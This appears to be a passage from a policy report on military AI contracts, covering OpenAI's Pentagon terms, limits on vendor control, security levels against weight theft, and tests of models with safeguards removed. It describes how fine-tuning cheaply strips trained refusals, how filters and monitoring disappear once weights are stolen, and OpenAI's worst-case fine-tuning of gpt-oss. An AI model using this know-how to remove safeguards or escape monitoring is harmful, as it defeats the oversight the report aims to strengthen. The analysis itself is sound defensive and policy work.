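OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the break with Anthropic. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it also protects three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of the models to direct autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. An amendment of 2 March added that the ban on deliberately monitoring Americans covers personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

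The published contract language is narrower than the red lines. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department relaxed its policy, the clause would appear to forbid less. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. In the published excerpts, however, the only policy with a version date is the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control has no date.

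OpenAI also relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is a stronger protection than the contract's wording, although a weapon with a reliable network link might not need its own copy.

Two former officials have questioned the surveillance terms. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract excluded intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI saw the word "intentional" as a weakness, because a ban on intentional surveillance may still allow surveillance that the department describes as incidental.

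The dispute over refusals concerns a different document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that the government released in response to a public records lawsuit. This version lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Biddle also obtained a paper that both sides signed on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same number.

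OpenAI says the released document was an early draft, and that the company rejected the language and the department agreed to remove it. The department says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. But the records request asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

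These papers show that the department asked for minimal refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed. The government could settle the question by releasing the final text. The clause would have been hard to enforce, because a refusal rate is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. In FitzGerald and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's refusal rate differed by about 15 percentage points between the veterans' questions and variations on them. If the contract named neither set, each side could have chosen the one that suited it.

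### Who should decide what a military model may do

The government's position rests on accountability. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, voters choose the president, and officers answer to both, whereas a software company answers to its owners. A supplier that forbids a lawful use therefore puts its own judgement above that of people the public can remove from office. The practical objection is that no commander could plan an operation around having to call a supplier for an exception. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to do this in real time for one of the company's limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that controls lawful uses creates uncertainty about a tool that missions depend on.

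Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards, which worried her. But she was also uneasy about private companies making wartime decisions that are the responsibility of states.

Developers can answer that a lawful use may still be unsafe. Amodei told the department that Anthropic set its limits because it knows how its models fail, not because it wants to second-guess military operations. Evidence from simulated crises supports some caution. Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their advice on escalation when only the order of the options changed, and no law stops a commander from relying on such unstable advice.

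Amodei argues that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Watching a whole population used to take thousands of analysts, any of whom could object or report it. A model that never refuses can do the same work without them, and on a classified network few outsiders would find out.

A buyer can address concerns about reliability without giving the supplier a veto, by setting a standard of accuracy for each task and keeping the model away from tasks where it fails. Concerns about abuse are harder for the department to answer, because it would be checking its own conduct. But a company is not a dependable check either, because it can change its policies and a ministry can replace it with a less demanding competitor, as the department did with Anthropic. Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees have more authority to stop abuse,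 provided they can see a record of what the model did.

### What enforces each kind of limit

The two companies' arrangements relied on different mechanisms.

| | Claude Gov, according to the district court | OpenAI's classified service, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System-level safeguards | A monitor that recorded risk scores but could not block anything | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
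| Could the developer see how the customer used the model? | No | Enough to verify that its red lines hold |
| Could the developer change the system after delivery? | No, only supply a new model for approval | Yes, by updating the classifiers |
| Use limits in the contract | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |

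A use limit that depends on trained refusals works only until somebody retrains the model to remove them. Retraining can cost as little as a few dollars, and a customer that holds the weights could do it without the developer's knowledge. The contract may forbid this, but the developer would have to learn of the breach before suing.

A limit enforced by filters holds only while the developer runs the servers. OpenAI can block a request today because the prompt passes through its classifiers. If the department moved the same model to its own machines, OpenAI would lose the ability to block requests and probably to see how people used the model. All the other technical protections in OpenAI's agreement therefore depend on the promise not to supply models for field devices.

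When a limit exists only in writing, like those on Claude Gov, someone must be able to check whether it is followed. In principle, the department's logs could have shown whether anyone had broken the policy, but Anthropic had no right to read them.

### OpenAI's terms and the rule on vendor control

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is meant to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects this and the memorandum's other principles to become contract requirements.

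Whether OpenAI's agreement meets the rule depends on whether the condition about knowledge and approval applies to all the listed acts or only to modification. On the stricter reading, it applies only to modification, and no company may have the capability to prevent use. OpenAI has that capability because it runs the service and its filters can block requests. Any developer-run cloud would fail to meet the rule for the same reason, including those the department has recently been buying.

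A looser reading seems closer to what the drafters wanted, since they accepted contractual clauses as a means of compliance. A clause can take away a company's right to switch off its own servers, even though the company would still be able to do it. Under this reading, OpenAI could keep running its filters if it told the government about each material change and waited for approval. That would still conflict with the company's statement that it retains "full discretion" over its safeguards.

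The parties may already have settled this in the February contract, which, according to The Intercept, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government has redacted completely. The memorandum also gives agencies some discretion. It directs them to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, and it allows waivers of up to a year for important missions.

Claude Gov came closer to meeting the technical part of the rule than OpenAI's service does. Anthropic could not access the installed model, and the department approved every replacement. The government nevertheless expelled Anthropic and signed with OpenAI, which has more control over its model in use. Anthropic differed from OpenAI in insisting on contract terms that the department would not accept. The appeals court's concern about the design of future versions would apply to any supplier that trains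 its own models, including both of these companies.

Requiring approval can also delay urgent fixes. AISI attributed part of the recent progress against jailbreaks to developers finding and fixing them faster. If a filter update waits weeks for approval, a known attack will work on the military network for weeks after the developer has blocked it elsewhere. A contract could allow the developer to install an urgent fix at once, provided that it notifies the department the same day and the department can reverse the change.

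The memorandum also ordered a new version of the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The published text of OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version, so the question of dates in the contract matters in practice.

### Terms a buyer could write

A contract cannot make trained refusals permanent, but it can control who changes them and ensure that someone notices when they change. The terms below follow from the experiments, and most would suit a government whatever its position on use limits.

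The contract should first list who may fine-tune the model or edit its weights. This work costs so little that a budget limit would not restrain anyone, so the contract has to restrict access. It could require two named officials to approve each job and its training data, and any subcontractor to hand over the data with the finished model. Buyers should also ask for the training examples to state the purpose of the training, since Betley and colleagues' results suggest that this can prevent broad misalignment.

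The contract should then require a retest after every change, including fine-tuning, compression, an altered instruction template, new filters and new standing instructions. Compressing a model or altering its template can affect its answers, and a contractor might do either without thinking of the result as a new version.

A retest needs a stated tolerance and enough questions to detect a breach of it. Suppose that a model refuses 95 percent of prohibited requests and the buyer wants to catch a fall to 91 percent. Domingues and colleagues measured a drop of about that size in a Llama model that had become markedly worse in other ways. For a test that catches the drop four times in five and raises a false alarm one time in twenty, the number of questions to put to each version is roughly

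n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates before and after the change. With these figures,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0819) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 635

Detecting a fall from 95 to 75 percent would take only about 46 questions, but smaller falls take more. An acceptance test with 50 questions could therefore pass a model that had lost a modest but important part of its safety tuning. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number needed somewhat, but the contract should still set that number in advance.

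The buyer also has to decide which safety behaviours must remain. A general demand for fewer refusals gives the supplier no reason to preserve anything else. The contract could instead include a list of requests the model must answer for an authorised user and a second list of requests it must still decline. Military lawyers would have to write much of the second list, because lawful and criminal requests can look alike. Each of the other behaviours that FitzGerald and colleagues want to preserve, such as protecting personal data, needs its own test.

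The list would also include behaviours other than refusals. A model should admit when it doesn't know something, express doubt where the evidence is weak, and not become more willing to recommend force. Studies of altered models suggest that suppressing refusals can weaken the first two behaviours. Nobody has directly tested whether it makes a model more willing to recommend force, so the buyer would have to compare the model's advice before and after the change.

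A record of versions makes these terms enforceable. For each version in service, the record would include a fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the name of the original model, the training data, the filters in force and the test results. After an incident, investigators could identify which version produced the advice. The department should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, because it may not be able to repair a bad update quickly.

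The most valuable contract term on use limits may be one that specifies who reads the logs. Claude Gov already produced risk scores that its developer could not see. A contract could require that such scores go to an inspector general or another office outside the chain of command, which would have to report serious cases to Congress. The department would then not be the only judge of its own conduct, and no company would have a veto over operations. This would still depend on the inspector's independence, and a unit that runs a model offline could delay or destroy its logs.

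The long withdrawal from Claude suggests that contracts should include exit terms. A supplier should have to keep serving the department for a fixed period after a decision to end service, whatever the reason. The department should also keep a second model tested and ready for each critical task. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to buy from several vendors. A second model is useful only if the department has put it through the same tests as the main one, since two models of similar ability may refuse very different requests.

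### Chinese models in the supply chain

Section 1532 of America's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bans Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's from the Department of Defense. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed a wider ban on Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies that have adopted such models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report warns that removing the models later would take years.

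The Cursor example shows that a ban would be hard to enforce, because a contractor could use an American product without knowing that it contains a Chinese model. Developers also publish adapted versions of Chinese models such as Qwen, and may rename them without disclosing their origin. Buyers would need the version record to name the original model, and suppliers would need to require the same information from their subcontractors.

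The ban could also hinder safety work. The Kent team, for example, used a DeepSeek model to make its cyber-security data safer for fine-tuning because many commercial models refused. A contractor bound by the ban would need an American or allied model that would not refuse the task.

A model's country of origin is weak evidence of how durable its safety tuning is. China's MiniMax did well in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, and the American Llama models were cheap to strip of their refusals. A department that complied fully with section 1532 would therefore still have to test every model it bought. There are still reasons to be wary of some Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, and a government may reasonably fear hidden behaviour in a rival's software.

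## Who holds the weights and what theft would change

The limits in a defence contract do not bind an adversary who steals a model's weights. The stolen copy includes the model's trained refusals but none of the protections that run on the developer's servers.

| Protection | What happens to it after theft |
|---|---|
| Refusals and caution trained into the weights | Remain until the thief trains them away |
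| Gaps in knowledge left by filtered training data | Remain until the thief supplies the missing material |
| Filters on prompts and replies | Gone |
| Monitoring and logs | Gone |
| Account bans | Gone, because the thief needs no account |
| Contract terms | No practical effect on a foreign state |
| Recall and repair | Impossible, so a jailbreak that works on the copy keeps working |

A thief still needs computers to run a stolen model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. Needing a commercial data centre might hinder a criminal group with a stolen model of a trillion weights, but a state can use its own.

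Since removing refusals costs a state so little, most of the protection has to come from preventing the theft.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for judging that protection is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Some are mundane, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

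RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
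| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

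Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even an administrator of the machine cannot read it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state hackers may know of flaws the defenders don't know about. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, and a company that prepares for criminals may not have considered them.

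The limit on output speed takes advantage of the size of a leading model. The minimum time to copy the weights over a network is

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, and the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, enough for about 25,000 tokens of text, copying the model would take 116 days. With the same limit, copying a model of 20 billion weights compressed to half a byte each would take only 28 hours. Copying the large model would also take less time if the thief compressed it or if the limit were higher, as a busy public service would need. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and cheap, while others said they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

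They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. One view was that SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How far developers have got

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them open to theft by a capable state. This estimate comes from outside the companies and is hard to check. The post also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group got in through a third party, as happened in the known leaks of weights, though reaching a model is not the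 same as copying its weights. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked independent audits.

Anthropic has changed its promises several times. According to the company's record of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in May, its plans in October 2024 included temporary access to weights with approval from several people, and fake weights to lure intruders. In May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. This exclusion matters because one of the most likely ways for an intelligence service to get the weights is through an employee with legitimate access.

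The policy also used to describe a higher standard, ASL-4, that would protect weights from theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critique written before the latest rewrite, noted that no other company said it wanted to protect against states, but found Anthropic's promise hard to believe without a more detailed plan. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the February structure and moves its notes on the old levels to an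 appendix.

OpenAI tightened its security when it saw what its next model could do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The announcement does not specify the class of attacker that these controls should stop, so a defence customer cannot tell from it what security level the controls meet.

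The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force. It plans for an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to 1 billion dollars. The weights would be kept in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only signed and tested code could run there, and anyone who needed to move out more data than the output limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted media. The aim is to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for their contributions, but says that this does not imply endorsement.

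Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do this alone. Private employers cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting would be good enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. One reason Nevo gives is that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources than a state, so measures RAND designed against human criminals in 2024 may not stop criminals with a current model.

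### What American law requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025, orders the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. It defines these systems to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and the software used for testing. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data.

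The required security depends on how much harm theft or tampering would do. Contractors with the most capable systems face the strictest requirements, which should give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the networks that carry intelligence and military command. The department must then add the requirements to its procurement rules, and they would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts a covered model under contract. Congress also told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so a company could argue that the strictest measures would delay its work too much.

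The section appears to cover only systems the department has acquired and the components involved in developing them. A developer's newest unreleased model, which may be the most attractive target, could fall outside the rules until the department acquires it.

Congress required a progress report on the framework to its defence committees by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department until the same date to adopt an AI security policy covering tampering, jailbreaks and attempts to extract models. It also required a report to Congress by 31 August on gaps in the department's existing practice.

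NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, also gave the department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices for all national security agencies. According to the White House text, four senior officials review the strategy before publication, so the agencies could have met the deadline without the public seeing the result. A buyer who doesn't want to wait for a finished standard could write a RAND level into the contract.

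The same memorandum tells defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies. These may include help with vetting staff, securing data centres and staging mock attacks, which could supply some of what Thiergart and colleagues think companies lack, but only to companies that choose to take part.

### Comparing the four ways of hosting

A government's choice of host affects how exposed the weights are, how far it depends on the vendor and who can change the model.

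| Arrangement | Exposure to theft | Dependence on the vendor | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run classified cloud | Copies guarded by the developer or its cloud contractor | High: the vendor could stop the service | The developer |
| Closed model on government servers | The developer's copies and the government's | Moderate: the model keeps running, but only the vendor can supply a successor | The government, if the contract and the installation allow it |
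| Device in the field | Every device an enemy might capture | Low during a mission, higher for updates | The unit's technical staff and, after capture, the enemy |
| Open-weight model adapted in-house | Only the adapted version is secret | Low | The government |

A thief needs only one copy of a model, so RAND warns that fully securing the main copy does not help if a less secure one exists elsewhere. Moving a commercial model to a classified network therefore does little to protect the model itself, because the developer still serves the public from copies on internet-connected machines. In 2024, RAND thought that standard industry methods could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The classified network does protect the military's prompts and any version of the model that exists only there.

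A government version of a model, such as Claude Gov, may itself be worth stealing. It refuses less than its commercial counterpart when it works with classified material, so a thief would have fewer refusals to remove.

Government servers are not automatically safer than a company's. They may have the guards, vetted staff and isolated networks that SL5 calls for, but RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. Classified hosting also changes who can watch for misuse. NTIA notes that running a model locally keeps the user's data from the developer but limits monitoring. On an isolated government network, the government would have to detect an intruder or a disloyal employee without the developer's help.

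The ability to alter a model also creates some exposure, because fine-tuning needs a program that can read and change the weights. Someone who only sends prompts never needs access to them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have authorised access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets staff start a fine-tuning job without being able to copy the result would ease the conflict. Thiergart and colleagues would confine all fine-tuning to the enclaves for this reason. A ministry that tunes its own models should do the same, even if it starts from a public one.

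Running a leading closed model in its developer's cloud adds few new custodians of the weights, but the military then relies on a company that can switch off or change the service. NSPM-11's rule on vendor control pushes agencies towards their own servers, which reduces that dependence but adds a site to defend. With an open-weight model, the government avoids most of this conflict between protecting the weights and depending on a vendor, since RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download, but the model will be some months behind the best.

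### Devices captured in the field

A data centre can have guards and alarms, and its owner will probably notice a break-in. But an enemy who captures a laptop or vehicle can take it to a laboratory and work on it for as long as necessary.

RAND assumed that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to detect. A model that runs on a portable machine has to be small, so it lacks this protection. One with 20 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

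Encrypting the storage protects a device that is switched off when the enemy captures it, provided the key is kept somewhere else. Keeping the key on a server would defeat the purpose of a device that works without a connection. A soldier could carry or memorise the key, though the enemy may obtain it that way too, or a tamper-resistant chip could hold it. None of these helps if the device is running and unlocked, because the enemy can then ask the model questions and try to read the weights from memory, where the processor needs them in usable form.

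Confidential computing is supposed to prevent that last step, but Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to withstand physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on a separate processor, rather than the AI chip itself, to isolate memory. The draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory of chips in data centres. A field device would need this protection at least as much, and it takes years to develop.

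An army can more easily limit what it loses. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is built on gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so an enemy who captured a device running it would gain only EdgeRunner's adaptations. Capturing a closed model would also expose its developer's work. OpenAI's promise to keep its models off field devices therefore protects its weights as well as its filters. The army could also tune each field model only for its unit's tasks, so that a captured device reveals less about the rest of the force.

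Time limits are another partial remedy. A device could erase its key unless somebody renewed it every few days, so anyone who captured the device would have to break in before the key was erased. But a patrol that lost contact for longer than that would also lose the use of its model, possibly when it needed the model most.

### What a stolen model could do

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, gives some idea of the stakes. It reports on a test in which two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, attacked Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional firm that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the network with help from a security company, and did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no valid login. They had to take control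 of the research division's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship a few months earlier, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, so 1 million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 such runs. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

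Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons why a real attack might be harder. No people or AI systems were responding to alarms, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But a human expert guiding the model or a larger budget might have improved the results.

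A thief's copy would differ somewhat from the model that AISI tested. It would lack the filters but keep the refusals trained into the weights. Even with its filters off, GPT-6 Astra refused most of OpenAI's hostile cyber prompts. The thief would have to fine-tune those refusals away without damaging the model's skill, and no published experiment shows how hard that is for Astra. Results from other models suggest that a state would manage it.

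Governments and companies also store weights on networks, so a stolen model could help its new owner steal another. A laboratory at SL5 would be a much harder target than Zero Energy, but security at SL3 depends partly on few groups having the skill and patience for a long intrusion. That is a weaker assumption when a model can work for 15 hours at a cost of 168 dollars.

### Whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting

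Some people may object that protecting the weights from theft isn't worth the expense. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so an adversary can wait and download something similar. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that they are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get past their safeguards. If similar models will soon be public, a government could spend the money on strengthening its own networks instead.

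This argument is persuasive for ordinary work. A foreign ministry that wants a model to translate documents or write code has little reason to risk stealing one, and a military that uses an open-weight model for the same tasks has no secret weights to guard.

The average lag is a less reliable guide for dangerous abilities. AISI warned that the narrowing gap in cyber skills did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Zero Energy shows how abrupt a jump can be, since one OpenAI flagship failed every attempt and the next succeeded in every run that finished. Someone with even a short head start with such a model could do a lot of damage.

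The lead also lasts longer than any one model. SL5 buildings and chips would not be ready until 2028 or 2029, by which time today's models will be obsolete, but the same enclave can protect each new model. Stolen weights might also help a rival train its own successor. RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* argues that disclosing the methods behind a model could erode a technological lead, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. Guarding weights alone would therefore protect only part of the lead.

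Military tuning also creates secrets, because a model trained on an army's conversations could reveal how its staff plan, what they ask about and what they get wrong. The enemy could also test thousands of prompts or planted instructions on the stolen copy unobserved, then use the successful ones against the army's live system. The ministry cannot recall the copy, but it can replace its own model and check that attacks on the old one no longer work. It has to learn of the theft first, so keeping a tested replacement ready is useful only if somebody is also watching for signs of a leak.

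## What government evaluations need to test

A government that cannot rule out the theft of a model needs to know beforehand what the thief would get. Most published safety tests don't show that, because testers examine the model as ordinary users receive it. A reassuring result from such a test is weak evidence about what the model would do after someone has changed it.

### Four questions a test can answer

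The usual test shows what a model does as delivered, with its trained refusals and filters in place. A tester needs only an ordinary account, and the results are useful to anyone who uses the model unchanged. But if an army trains the model further on its own records, it creates a different model, which also needs testing.

Governments also need to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, which is roughly the ability a thief would have after some work. They can also measure how much work it takes to remove the safeguards, in training examples, computing, money and skill. The fullest published attempt to measure ability without safeguards is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025).

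| Question | What the tester needs | Published tests that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do as delivered? | An ordinary account | The Army veterans' questions; Tech Against Terrorism's pilot |
| What does it do after the customer's own tuning? | The original and the tuned version | The Kent team's cyber-security experiments; the edited versions of EdgeRunner 20B |
| What can it do with its safeguards off? | A version without filters and, ideally, without refusals | AISI's Zero Energy test; Wallace and colleagues |
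| What does it cost to undo the safeguards? | Permission to attack the model, and a record of every attempt | AISI's expert hours; FAR.AI's estimates in dollars; TamperBench |

A government tester who confuses these questions can mistake a refusal for a lack of dangerous knowledge. On one test about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained away the refusals and improved its knowledge of biology, it outscored the experts, who got about 20 percent.

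"Safeguards off" can mean different things. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which does not remove any refusals trained into the weights, but used Kimi K3 as its developer hosted it. This made little difference for cyber work. In biology, where many models refuse more, the same procedure could make one model look less capable than another only because it refused more often.

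What a ministry most needs to test depends on where the model's weights are kept. If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the ministry mainly needs to know how it behaves as delivered and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards with prompts. If the model runs on a device in the field, the ministry should assume the device will be captured, so it should test what the model can do without safeguards. If the ministry tunes an open-weight model in-house, it has to test whether its own version is safe and how dangerous the public version is, because an adversary can download the latter.

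### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues thought this didn't measure the relevant risk, since a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. So they fine-tuned a near-final version themselves before the release.

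They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build such a model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants, and ran it on the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

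One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, to find out whether it could reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

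For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of it aimed at its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of experts at finding these mistakes, including on one test where the experts' benchmark was 54 percent.

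The comparison with other models mattered more to OpenAI's decision. For the upper reference point, OpenAI used a version of its closed model o3 that was trained not to refuse. It had judged o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Overall, the altered model was somewhat more capable in biology than the open-weight models then available.

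The cyber training achieved very little. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared program to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because of problems such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

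The study is also relevant to filtering training data. OpenAI had cut several of the biology datasets used to pretrain gpt-oss by about half. It had not done this for its closed model o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well in biology after the team trained the refusals out of both. Halving the data is far milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is weak evidence about stricter filters.

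OpenAI reported that its safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company released the original weights but not the altered ones.

### What the study left open

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their specialist data was fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and did not try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. But they also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher if they had, so the results probably overstate how much danger gpt-oss added beyond those models.

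They also warn against comparing each release only with its predecessors. If every new open-weight model is slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass that test even as the total increase in danger grows larger than anyone would have accepted in one step. The later release of GLM-5.3 supports their warning, since anyone can download it and it can build complete exploits, which is far beyond what gpt-oss can do.

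METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited reviewers to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR rated six of the 17 as urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The partly addressed recommendation may explain the difference.

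That unfinished item was a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered model scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not that it stayed below the thresholds OpenAI used for its decision. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

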